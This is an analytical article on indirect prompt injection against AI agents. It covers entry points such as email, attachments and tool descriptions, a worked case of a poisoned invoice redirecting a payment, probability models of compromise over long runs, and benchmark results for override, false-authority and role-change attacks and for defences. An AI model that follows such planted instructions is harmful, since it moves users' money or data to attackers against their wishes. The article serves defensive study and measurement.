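# Indirect prompt injection in long-running AI agents: how long contexts and repeated planning enlarge the attack surface

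## How an agent loop works and how planted text enters it

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of AI system that underlies chatbots. The attacker plants text where the software may read it while working for someone else, such as on a web page or in an email, and never interacts with the software directly. If the attack succeeds, the model acts on the planted text as though it came from the person it is working for.

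An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a command line. It plans, calls a tool, reads the result and plans again. A web page that misleads an agent can do more harm than one that makes a chatbot give a bad answer, because the agent can send out a file, pay a bill or delete a mailbox.

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, and prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection so hard that few clean exploits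 reach a public database. This may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had so far found easier targets.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words coded as numbers, and computes what is likely to come next. Everything goes into the same sequence, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the web page the agent has just opened. Developers tag each part with a role, such as "user" or "tool", and train the model to give some roles more weight than others. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the roles in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are system, developer, user and assistant, in decreasing order of weight.

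The model learns to respect these tags in training, and nothing outside that training enforces them. Databases once had a problem that looks similar. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a piece of a database command into a form, and the database runs it. Programmers cured this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the values so that the database can never execute a value. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models may never get such a cure, because inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. The author, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy, in computer security, is a program with privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using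 them on its behalf. (Researchers dispute whether a better design could separate data from instructions after all.)

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect the internal activations of several models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the classifier assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 per cent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with all tags removed and 85 per cent with the whole conversation wrapped in user tags. In that last case,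 the classifier assigned the same passages only a 2 per cent probability of being user text.

The style of the text therefore outweighed its label. The same happened in the case that matters for agents. In one model, text written like a user's message but tagged as tool output registered as 88 per cent user and 9 per cent tool. One gardening conversation would be thin evidence by itself, and a classifier's probabilities are an indirect measure, but Ye and colleagues also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2 per cent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. In a separate test, they used planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Rewording it to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument reduced the success rate from 61 to 10 per cent.

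Models do not obey everything they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake command in a web page, it succeeded in 0 to 2 per cent of attempts against every model they tried except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26 per cent. They suspect that the models had mostly memorised what common attacks look like. The chance that a model resists an attack varies with the attack's wording.

### The loop

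*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) gave the agent loop its usual form, in which a model alternates between written thoughts and actions and receives the result of each action as an observation. To answer a question, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on the page it had found, or finish with an answer. The thoughts changed nothing in the outside world, but they shaped later steps because they were added to the context, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step. The model used them to write down a plan, note its progress, and re-plan, which means changing the remaining steps, when a search turned up something unexpected.

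Yao and colleagues kept runs short, with a limit of seven steps on one set of questions and five on another, because more steps did not help. They also examined a sample of failures on the first set and found that in 23 per cent of them a search had returned nothing useful. Even with no attacker involved, such a result threw the model's reasoning off course, and it had trouble recovering.

For the study of attacks it helps to split the context by who wrote each part. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, a set of injection tests on an agent with live email, chat and web access, do this with four components. With shorter letters than theirs, the context at step $t$ is

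$$C_t = (D,\ U,\ H_t,\ O_t)$$

where $D$ is the developer's instructions, $U$ the user's request, $H_t$ the agent's own earlier messages and actions, and $O_t$ the observations so far. The next action depends on all four:

$$a_t = \pi(C_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and its settings. If $a_t$ is a tool call, the tool runs and returns an observation $o_t$, and the software adds the call and the observation to the context to make $C_{t+1}$. If $a_t$ is a final message to the user, the run ends.

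$D$ and $U$ change little while $H_t$ and $O_t$ grow. Bolin writes that each new prompt in Codex begins with the whole of the previous one, so a page the agent opened at step 3 is still in the prompt at step 60. When the prompt nears the model's context limit, Codex performs context compaction, which replaces the earlier parts with a shorter version. A single user request may lead to hundreds of tool calls, far more than the seven steps of 2022.

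An indirect injection changes one item in $O_t$. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ARGUS*, write it as a payload $p$, the planted text, joined to an observation $o_j$ that the agent would have read anyway:

$$\tilde{o}_j = o_j \oplus p$$

Every later context then contains $\tilde{o}_j$ in place of $o_j$, and the attack works if some later action differs in substance from the one the agent would otherwise have taken. Researchers measuring attacks usually require more than a changed action. Zhao and colleagues count a success only when the planted text influenced the run and the attacker's concrete goal was achieved, so a run in which the agent only gets confused does not count.

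### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised it, chose the name by analogy with SQL injection. He used it for attacks that exploit the joining of a developer's trusted text with untrusted text. In the original, direct form, the attacker is the user. For example, a user of a translation service types an instruction to do something else instead of a sentence to translate.

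Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, for example to obtain dangerous instructions that it would normally refuse to give. It doesn't depend on subverting a developer's text. Willison, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, holds that an attack is prompt injection only if someone has combined trusted and untrusted text. In practice the techniques overlap. Ye and colleagues treat a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message is disguised as text with more authority, such as the developer's instructions.

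In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the application, and the user is typically the victim. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023, when companies had just begun to connect chatbots to search engines and email. They pointed out that until then people had assumed the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that text invisible to the user on a web page could steer Bing Chat when the user had the page open beside it. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built.

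Greshake and colleagues also sorted the ways of delivering a payload. An attacker can leave it somewhere public for a search to retrieve, email it to the target, or get the user to copy and paste it. The attacker can also hide it, for instance in an image or behind a short first text that only makes the model fetch a longer one. The demonstrations gave no success rates, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Two of the paper's points have become more important since. Greshake and colleagues noticed that an attacker might need only to state a goal, because the model could work out the steps, and they called for study of the security consequences of "more autonomy and less human oversight".

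### What the attacker controls

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. In the usual one for indirect injection, the attacker can write some of the text that ends up in $O_t$, but cannot change the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model, or the software that runs it. The attacker usually cannot see the agent's context either, so they have to guess what the agent will be doing when it reads their text. If the agent is a commercial product, though, they can often test their attack on their own copy.

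Requests and observations are not always easy to separate. When a user pastes in a passage from the attacker's website, the attacker's words arrive inside $U$. In a group chat, the software may pass a stranger's message to the model in a role that normally carries instructions. Zhao and colleagues classify such messages as untrusted regardless of their label. In their tests of five models from the first half of 2026, planted group-chat messages succeeded every time, while the attack success rate across all 169 cases ranged from 10.7 to 29.6 per cent, depending on the model.

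The attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put text that may influence the agent's actions. Zhao and colleagues tested seven such places on a real machine, and Weng and colleagues tested six kinds in banking, travel and office tasks. Together, these places cover most of what an agent reads.

| Entry point | How text gets from there into the context | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
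| Web pages | The agent searches and opens results | Anyone who can publish or comment |
| Email | The agent reads the inbox | Anyone who has the address |
| Attachments and other files | The agent opens a document | The sender, or anyone who has edited the file |
| Code repositories and packages | The agent reads, installs or runs outside code | The maintainers and contributors |
| Group chats | A participant addresses the agent | Any member of the group |
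| Tool descriptions | The agent reads what a tool does before using it | The tool's supplier |
| Installed skills | The agent follows ready-made guidance for a type of job | The skill's author |
| Memory | The agent looks up notes it kept earlier | Anyone whose text found its way into those notes |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent hands over a result or a task | Anyone who can influence that agent |

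Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they enter the context before the agent opens any documents. They can also change during a run. Codex can connect to tools on outside servers, and Bolin notes that these servers can change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation.

### A month of invoices

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to pay the month's twenty supplier invoices. The agent can read the firm's mailbox, open attachments, look up suppliers on the web and make payments from the firm's account. An attacker has broken into the mailbox of one supplier, a packaging company, and added a paragraph to its invoice saying that the company has changed banks and giving a new account number. The sender's address, order number and amount are all genuine.

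At the start, the context holds only $D$ and $U$. The owner's request contains no amounts or account numbers, so the agent has to find them. At step 1 it lists the inbox. It then plans to handle the invoices one at a time, opening each email and its attachment, looking up the supplier and paying. This takes 81 tool calls, 61 of which return text that someone outside the firm may have written.

The agent processes the first six invoices without trouble, finishing at step 25. At step 26 it opens the packaging company's email, an ordinary covering note. At step 27 it opens the attachment and the payload enters the context, which counts as one encounter. At step 28 it looks up the supplier and finds a real company at the right address. The company's website gives no bank details, which is normal, so the search neither confirms the change nor casts doubt on it.

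The outcome depends on step 29. The model may treat the change of account as suspicious and ask the owner, or check old payments and find that the account numbers differ. It may also enter the number on the invoice into the payment form, as it did for the previous six invoices, and send the money to the attacker. A payment is a consequential action, a tool call with effects outside the agent, and nothing later in the run will reverse it. The agent then pays the other thirteen invoices with the payload still in its context. It makes the last payment at step 81 and reports in its closing message that it has paid all twenty invoices.

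The payload in this run need not look like a command, and the agent cannot ignore the attachment because it needs the account number from it. Weng and colleagues test agents on similar tasks, where the user's request omits information that only the documents can supply. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, and the bill contains a hidden request for a second payment to another account, described as a service charge. The attack uses the same payment tool as the user's task. A human reviewer may not catch it. Giskard (2025), a company that tests AI systems, describes a similar case in its summary of OWASP's list of risks for agents, in which a finance assistant reads a poisoned invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account, and the manager approves it.

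Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* attributes many of the dangers to agents that treat untrusted text as instructions, chain tools together, act under somebody else's identity and keep running across sessions. Suppose the invoice agent's owner hands it the whole year's accounts after a good first month. The risk from injection can then change in five ways. First, the agent reads far more outside documents, so it encounters more of any payloads among them. Second, it may resist each payload less reliably if the model handles a long, crowded context worse than a short one. Third, the effects may last longer, for instance if the false account number gets into the supplier list that the agent will use next month. Fourth, its actions may be more powerful if it can now change supplier records and approve new suppliers as well as make payments. Fifth, there may be fewer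 human checks if the owner has stopped looking at payments before they go out. The risk need not increase in all five ways at once. For example, a newer model may resist each payload better while its owner gives it more to read, more authority and less supervision.

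## How the chance of compromise grows with the number of steps

The invoice agent reads about sixty pieces of outside text to pay one month's bills, and would read more than seven hundred in a year. How much that adds to the risk depends on whether the agent meets a payload, whether it follows it, and whether it then has a tool that can do what the attacker wants. For a single observation, the chance of a compromise is

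$$r = q \times f \times a$$

where $q$ is the chance that the observation contains a payload, $f$ the chance that the agent follows a payload it has read, and $a$ the chance that a suitable consequential action is available when it does. An agent that can only read and summarise has an $a$ near zero. Planted text may still distort its summary, but it can't make the agent send money.

Security tests usually fix two of the three by putting the payload where the agent will find it and supplying the tool that the attack needs, so the attack success rate they report mostly measures $f$. In ordinary use $q$ may be very small, in which case the success rate from a test is much higher than the chance that an ordinary run is compromised.

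### The exposure formula

Let $p = f \times a$ be the chance that one encounter ends in a compromise. The agent gets through that encounter unharmed with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is the same every time and the encounters are independent, it gets through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one compromise is

$$P_n = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If an agent withstands 999 of every 1,000 payloads, $p$ is 0.1 per cent. The chance of compromise is then about 5 per cent after 50 encounters, 39 per cent after 500 and 86 per cent after 2,000. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of encounters, because $P_n$ is close to $np$ while $np$ is small. The risk reaches 50 per cent at about 693 encounters and then flattens.

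In this formula, $n$ is the number of payloads, not steps. Few single runs would contain 2,000 payloads, though a company running thousands of agents might encounter that many. For a run with $T$ observations, the formula becomes $1-(1-qp)^T$. If, for illustration, one outside document in 100 carries a payload and one payload in 100 succeeds, the invoice agent's 61 outside texts give a 0.6 per cent chance of compromise in a month, or about 7 per cent over twelve months.

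Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula for repeated jailbreak attempts. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 attempts succeeds is about 60 per cent. They warn that the formula may not hold when attacks adapt or when requests differ in difficulty, both of which also happen with injection.

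### How many steps agents take

The available figures on run length come from coding agents, whose makers can see whole sessions. Anthropic can follow sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, from start to finish, but for agents that customers build on its models, it analyses tool calls one at a time and can't reconstruct the sequences they belong to.

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13.5 million US sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) covers about 4,300 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, collected from 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026. Both papers distinguish a session, which may contain many user messages, from the work an agent does after one message.

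| Tool calls | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, per session | 13 | 43.6 | 111 |
| Copilot, per user message | 4 | 7.6 | 21 |
| Claude Code and Codex, per session | 25 | 101.4 | 176 |
| Claude Code and Codex, per user message | 2 | 10.8 | 30 |

The typical unattended stretch is therefore short. In Copilot, the median is 63 seconds and the 90th percentile is six and a half minutes. A small minority of long runs accounts for much of the exposure. Liu and colleagues found that the 7.8 per cent of sessions long enough to trigger context compaction made 39 per cent of all tool calls. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the top 1 per cent of sessions had at least 1,438 tool calls each. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) left OpenAI's agent to build a design tool from an empty folder, and it ran uninterrupted for about 25 hours. That run was an experiment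 to find the limit and does not represent normal use.

Most of these calls don't bring in text written by strangers, because a coding agent spends much of its time reading its user's own files, editing them and running tests. Even in a remarkably hostile environment where one call in 100 returned a payload, the agent would encounter about 14 payloads in a 1,438-call session. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance of compromise would be about 1.4 per cent.

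Small rates matter more to a company that serves millions of sessions than to any one user. The Copilot data include 775 million tool calls in one week. If one call in 100,000 had returned a payload and agents had followed one payload in 1,000, there would have been about eight compromises that week. These rates are also invented, but with rates like them, an agent could be safe enough for each user and still cause regular incidents for its maker.

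### Failures are not independent

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, includes figures that can be used to check whether injection attempts succeed independently of one another. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while Shade, an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, attempted prompt injections. The attack was adaptive, meaning it was revised in response to the particular model or defence it faced. When the model reasoned at length before acting and had no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With up to 200 attempts at each of the attacker's goals, at least one succeeded for 78.6 per cent of the goals.

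If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have passed 80 per cent at the ninth attempt and been almost 100 per cent long before the 200th. The table below shows the same comparison for other tests in the system card, with the last column calculated by applying the exposure formula to the rate for one attempt.

| Test, with extended reasoning | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured after all attempts | If independent |
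|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 9.7% | 200 | 57.1% | 100% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.4% | 10 | 18.8% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6, browser | 0.29% | 10 | 2.1% | 2.9% |

In every row, the measured figure is lower than the figure that assumes independent attempts. This is true even in the 200-attempt tests, where the attacker could learn from its failures, which should have raised the measured figure. The most likely explanation is that some goals are much easier than others. Suppose an attacker has ten goals and achieves two of them on every attempt but never achieves the other eight. On average, 20 per cent of attempts succeed, and after 200 attempts at each goal the attacker has still achieved only 20 per cent of the goals.

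All of the 200-attempt results for graphical interfaces are multiples of one fourteenth, so Anthropic apparently tested 14 goals. If so, the 78.6 per cent result means that attacks achieved 11 of the goals within 200 attempts and failed at the other three. The figure is rough, because one goal more or less would change it by seven points.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out what unequal difficulty does to the curve. They studied jailbreaks, so only the statistics carry over. Each target has its own success rate $\theta$, and these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The expected share of targets that survive $N$ attempts is then approximately

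$$E\left[(1-\theta)^N\right] \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\, N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a single fixed $p$, the surviving share halves after every so many further attempts. Here the easy targets fall early and the hard ones remain, so each halving takes longer than the one before. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is within the range they measured, halving the survivors takes four times as many attempts.

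From 100 attempts per target, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within two percentage points on average, compared with twelve for a simpler baseline. They also found that one attack could be less likely than another to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to have succeeded by the fifteenth, so a single-attempt test may rank attacks wrongly. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports an even more uneven pattern, again for jailbreaks. Some targets were jailbroken on nearly every try, while a large share were never jailbroken in 100 tries, and a beta distribution could not fit both groups.

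Variation in difficulty slows the curve only if successive encounters are similarly difficult. If a supplier puts the same injected paragraph in fifty invoices, an agent that ignored the first copy will probably ignore the rest. If fifty unrelated attackers each plant a different payload, the encounters are independent, and the exposure formula can hold with the average $p$ even if some payloads always work and others never do. A real run is somewhere in between, because the payloads vary but the model, the developer's instructions and the user's task stay the same.

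If the average chance of compromise per encounter is $p$, the chance of at least one compromise in $n$ encounters is between $p$ and $np$, regardless of how the encounters depend on one another. For 500 encounters with an average chance of 0.1 per cent, the range is 0.1 to 50 per cent, and the formula gives 39 per cent. Anthropic's measurements suggest that the true chance is more often below the formula's figure than above it.

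Correlation doesn't change the average number of compromises. If each encounter has a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise, 2,000 encounters produce two on average, whether the compromises are scattered or clustered. Clustering makes a single user less likely to be compromised at all, but it also means that when a company's customers all use the same model, a payload that works once may work on many of them. Anthropic makes this point about public web pages, where one payload could compromise any agent that processes the page.

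### An attacker's attempts and a run's encounters

The 78.6 per cent figure comes from a test in which the attacker revised and retried attacks on the same goal, so it doesn't measure the risk to an agent that meets 200 payloads in one run. In a real run, the attacker usually plants the text once and can't watch the agent read it. Other payloads may come from different people with different goals. The agent's history also changes during the run. It may detect a clumsy payload early and alert the user, who stops the run, or it may follow one and leave the damage in its context for every later step.

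An attacker who has a copy of the same product can rehearse by making 200 attempts in private, then plant only the version that worked. The victim's agent then meets a strong payload the first time it encounters one. A defender may therefore face a higher $p$ from rehearsal and a higher $n$ from a longer run at the same time.

The graphical test also used a simplified setting in which the injections were always discoverable, and Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments. In the browser test, it counted only the injections the model had viewed, which separates the chance of following an injection from the chance of encountering one. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on another Gray Swan test.

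Repetition alone can expose a weakness. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, without a jailbreak. When they tried each request once, the stricter of two automatic graders found no harmful answers. They then asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request, and the same grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A cruder grader, which checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, counted all 50 requests as successes, partly because it accepted incoherent replies. A single grading error among 100 answers can turn a failure into a success, so measuring success over many attempts requires a more reliable grader than measuring it over one. Anthropic's browser test used a program to check whether the attack had taken effect, which is less prone to this problem.

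### Where in the run the payload sits

The formula gives the third tool result the same chance of compromising the agent as the thirtieth. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (May 2026), Rashidi tested whether position matters. The 460 trials used 20 scenarios in five groups: leaking a calendar, redirecting email, leaking files, raising someone's access rights and deleting data. The agent could complete each scenario's task by using three tools in order. Rashidi added a payload to the result of one tool and counted the attack as successful if the attacker's address, file or other target appeared in the arguments of a consequential tool call. This never happened without a payload.

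The main model was GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024 and far behind current ones. The attack succeeded in 60 per cent of runs when the payload was in the first tool's result, 20 per cent when it was in the second, 10 per cent in the third and none in the fourth or fifth. In most of the trials with later payloads, the agent never saw the payload, so the decline doesn't show that agents grow more resistant as they work. For example, when the agent was asked what meetings the user had that week, it checked the calendar and answered, so a payload in the contacts list, the second tool, had no effect.

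The next table separates the two causes. The final column shows what the success rate would have been if only the number of encounters had changed and the agent had always followed payloads at the first-tool rate of 12 in 18.

| Payload in the result of | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Success rate, all 20 runs | Rate if only encounters had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 18 | 12 | 60% | 60% |
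| Second tool | 7 | 4 | 20% | 23% |
| Third tool | 7 | 2 | 10% | 23% |
| Fourth tool | 4 | 0 | 0% | 13% |
| Fifth tool | 1 | 0 | 0% | 3% |

About 37 of the 40 points lost between the first and second tools were lost because agents didn't reach the payload. None of the tasks needed a fourth or fifth tool, so an agent could reach a payload there only by making calls the task didn't require.

Agents may also be less likely to follow a payload that they reach later. Among the runs that reached the payload, the share that followed it fell from 12 of 18 at the first tool to 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. The gap between the first and third tools could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18, Fisher's exact test). Pooling the third, fourth and fifth tools gives 2 of 12, which is harder to attribute to chance. Rashidi suggests that two harmless results may settle the agent into its task, so that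 a later instruction looks out of place. But the runs that got that far were also on tasks that took longer, and this difference could explain the drop instead.

The counts are also uncertain because Rashidi inferred encounters with the payload from the number of tool calls instead of checking what the agent had read. A programming error kept the payload from reaching the agent in five combinations of scenario and position, and Rashidi may have counted some of those runs as resistance. The study can't establish how resistance changes with depth, and it provides no evidence about step 50.

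Rashidi also varied the limit on how many turns the agent could take. The abstract, the text and the results table report that a payload at the first tool succeeded in 60 per cent of runs with a limit of three turns, 60 per cent with five and 65 per cent with seven. A diagram of the study's design gives 10 per cent for the limit of three, which contradicts the 12 successes in 20 runs recorded elsewhere and appears to be an error. The similar rates are expected when tasks take three tool calls or fewer, because the agent rarely reaches the limit. Allowing more steps than a task needs doesn't add encounters with untrusted content. A task that needs more steps can add them, but the study included no such tasks.

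The attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 at any payload position. When the payload was in the first tool's result, the model called no tools in nine of the 20 runs. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not follow the payload. The zero success rate therefore reflects both resistance to the attack and a reluctance to use tools, and forcing the model to use tools in deployment would remove the second protection.

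Rashidi recommends that a defender who can filter only one tool result filter the first, because 12 of the 18 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini occurred there. That advice is sound for three-step tasks. In the file-leaking scenarios, though, the payload was most effective in the second tool's result, with three successes in four, because the agent had to open the file to do its job. In a run with 60 outside documents, filtering only the first would leave the other 59 unfiltered.

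### Pairs of sources and actions

Each untrusted source an agent reads can in principle trigger each consequential action it can take, so an agent with $s$ sources and $c$ actions has $s \times c$ source-action pairs. The invoice agent reads emails, attachments and web pages and can take one consequential action, paying, so it has three pairs. If its owner also lets it change supplier records and approve new suppliers, it has nine. Connecting it to a chat service adds both a source, outsiders' messages, and an action, sending messages, which brings the count to sixteen. The combined number of sources and actions has then doubled from four to eight, while the number of pairs has grown more than fivefold.

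The risk need not grow at the same rate as this count of routes. An attacker can use only the sources they can write to, and a payload may work through one pair and fail through another. In Rashidi's study, the agent would send a supposed regulator a financial report it had just read, an action close to its task, but no payload got it to add a secret recipient to a thank-you note. In five of the 20 scenarios, the attack failed at every position, which Rashidi attributes to requests that were destructive or far from the user's task.

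An agent can leak private information only if it has access to that information, reads untrusted content, and can take an action that sends data out. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can send its own has little to leak until someone connects it to the company's files. Anthropic singles out the combination of access to private data and the ability to act as particularly dangerous.

Adding tools raises $a$, the chance that a suitable action is available, but only up to a point. Once an agent can send, pay and delete, most attackers already have the actions they need, so another adds little. Each new source the agent reads, however, still gives attackers another place to plant text. Counting tools can also mislead, because a single tool, such as a command line, can send files out, delete them and install software.

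## What a long context does to resistance

The exposure formula assumes that an agent is equally likely to follow a payload wherever it appears in a run. But the invoice agent could read the packaging company's invoice soon after the owner's request, or only after nearly sixty other emails, attachments and web pages. The formula underestimates the risk of long runs if a model resists the same payload less well when more harmless text surrounds it.

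Most of the evidence comes from tests on single long documents. In these tests, extra text makes little difference to models without a defence, many of which are already easy to steer, but it can undo defences that work almost perfectly on short texts.

### Attacks in long documents

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests four jobs in which a model reads a long document and reaches a judgement: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. Each job has 100 documents generated with GPT-5 and a set of real ones. The documents run from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas most earlier benchmarks used tens to a few hundred. The attacker wants a high score for the paper, a place on the shortlist, approval of the code, or a link of their choosing in the email summary. The benchmark tries each attack once on each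 document.

The next table averages the results for the four jobs on the generated documents. The "no payload" column gives the share of clean documents on which the model happened to do what the attacker wanted. The override attack falsely states that the task is finished and tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The false-authority attack is written as a message from someone in charge, such as the conference organisers.

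| Model | No payload | Override | False authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 65% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4% | 72% | 92% |
| Apertus-8B | 6% | 64% | 88% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 6% | 66% | 90% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 6% | 65% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9% | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 28% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 33% | 83% |

Six of the eight models are small and open-weight, but the false-authority attack also averaged 61 per cent on GPT-5.6, a much newer commercial model, and 98 per cent on Qwen3.5-9B. The attack may work partly because of the claims it contains. In the paper-review job, the planted message also includes a claim that the paper has won awards, which might reasonably affect a score if it were true.

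These rates show that attacks work in long documents, but not that length helps them. Wording alone can change the success rate considerably. On GPT-4.1, the override attack succeeded on 2 per cent of the email threads and the false-authority attack on 68 per cent of the same threads. In short agent runs, Rashidi found that a plainly worded payload succeeded 25 per cent of the time, and one that assigned the agent a new role succeeded 75 per cent of the time. Each wording was tested in only 20 runs, so the difference could partly be chance. A test of whether length helps attacks therefore has to keep the wording fixed.

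### Defences that pass short tests

Liu, Jia and colleagues also compared how the same defences performed on their long documents and on three short benchmarks. MetaSecAlign 8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. After a detector flags a document, PromptLocate tries to find the planted passage and cut it out. SecInfer uses extra computation when the model answers.

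| Benchmark | No defence | SecInfer | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection (short) | 67% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (short) | 61% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| AgentDojo (short) | 28% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LongPIBench (long) | 98% | 91% | 45% | 78% |

The large difference between the rows may not be due to length alone, because the tasks and the attackers' goals also differ, and perhaps the attacks. The paper describes the comparison as using the override attack throughout, but every figure in the long-document row equals the average reported elsewhere in the paper for the false-authority attack. If the short benchmarks used the override attack, the long-document tests used a stronger one. The paper also names Llama-3.1-8B as the model, but the undefended success rates in the detailed results match those for Qwen3-8B instead.

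A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of length. For the paper-review job, the researchers kept the paper, attack, model and system prompt fixed and varied how much of the paper they supplied. They changed the task instruction slightly, asking for a judgement based only on the sections provided.

| Text supplied | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
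| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper, from the length experiment | 98% | 45% | 78% |
| Full paper, from the main paper-review results | 100% | 56% | 100% |

The two rows for the full paper should agree, but they don't. For every defence the length experiment covers, its figures match the averages over all four jobs, so they are probably not results for paper review. If the main results are used instead, PromptLocate's rate rises from 13 to 56 per cent and MetaSecAlign's from 0 to 100 per cent. The increases are larger than sampling error with either set of figures, since the uncertainty with 100 documents is at most about ten percentage points each way.

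The undefended model followed the payload 92 per cent of the time with only the abstract. A longer context could raise that rate by at most 8 percentage points, so the experiment can't show whether length weakens an undefended model. Because it tested only three lengths, it also can't show whether MetaSecAlign degrades gradually or fails suddenly between two sections and a whole paper. Liu, Jia and colleagues caution that their result for the 8-billion-parameter version may not apply to the stronger 70-billion-parameter version.

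### A paired test with room to move

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) reports a paired test in which some models had some resistance to begin with. The researchers took 694 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer, and had GPT-5.4-mini write a long version of each passage by expanding the text around the key sentence. Short passages in this line of work are 100 to 300 words long, and the long versions averaged 4,032 words. The researchers tried five attack wordings on three open-weight models at both lengths.

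The following table gives the attack success rate per attempt, averaged over the five wordings, for short and then long passages. The reminder comes before the data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The warning says the data may contain malicious content. Marking sets the untrusted text apart with delimiters, and the "sandwich" repeats the user's instruction after the data.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
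|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
| Warning | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Marking | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| Sandwich | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |

Without a defence, context length made little difference on average to how often attacks succeeded, even where there was plenty of room for an increase. The simplest attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-70B went from 37 to 38 per cent. But the rate for an attack that uses escape characters to break the formatting rose from 43 to 58 per cent on the same model, while the rate for the simplest attack on Qwen3-30B fell from 58 to 51 per cent.

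On Llama-3.1-70B, the reminder and the warning stopped working in the long passages, and both left the model slightly worse off than with no defence. On Qwen3-30B, the warning kept its effect, reducing the success rate by about 12 points in short passages and 14 in long ones. The reminder had little benefit to lose on that model because it had barely helped even in short passages.

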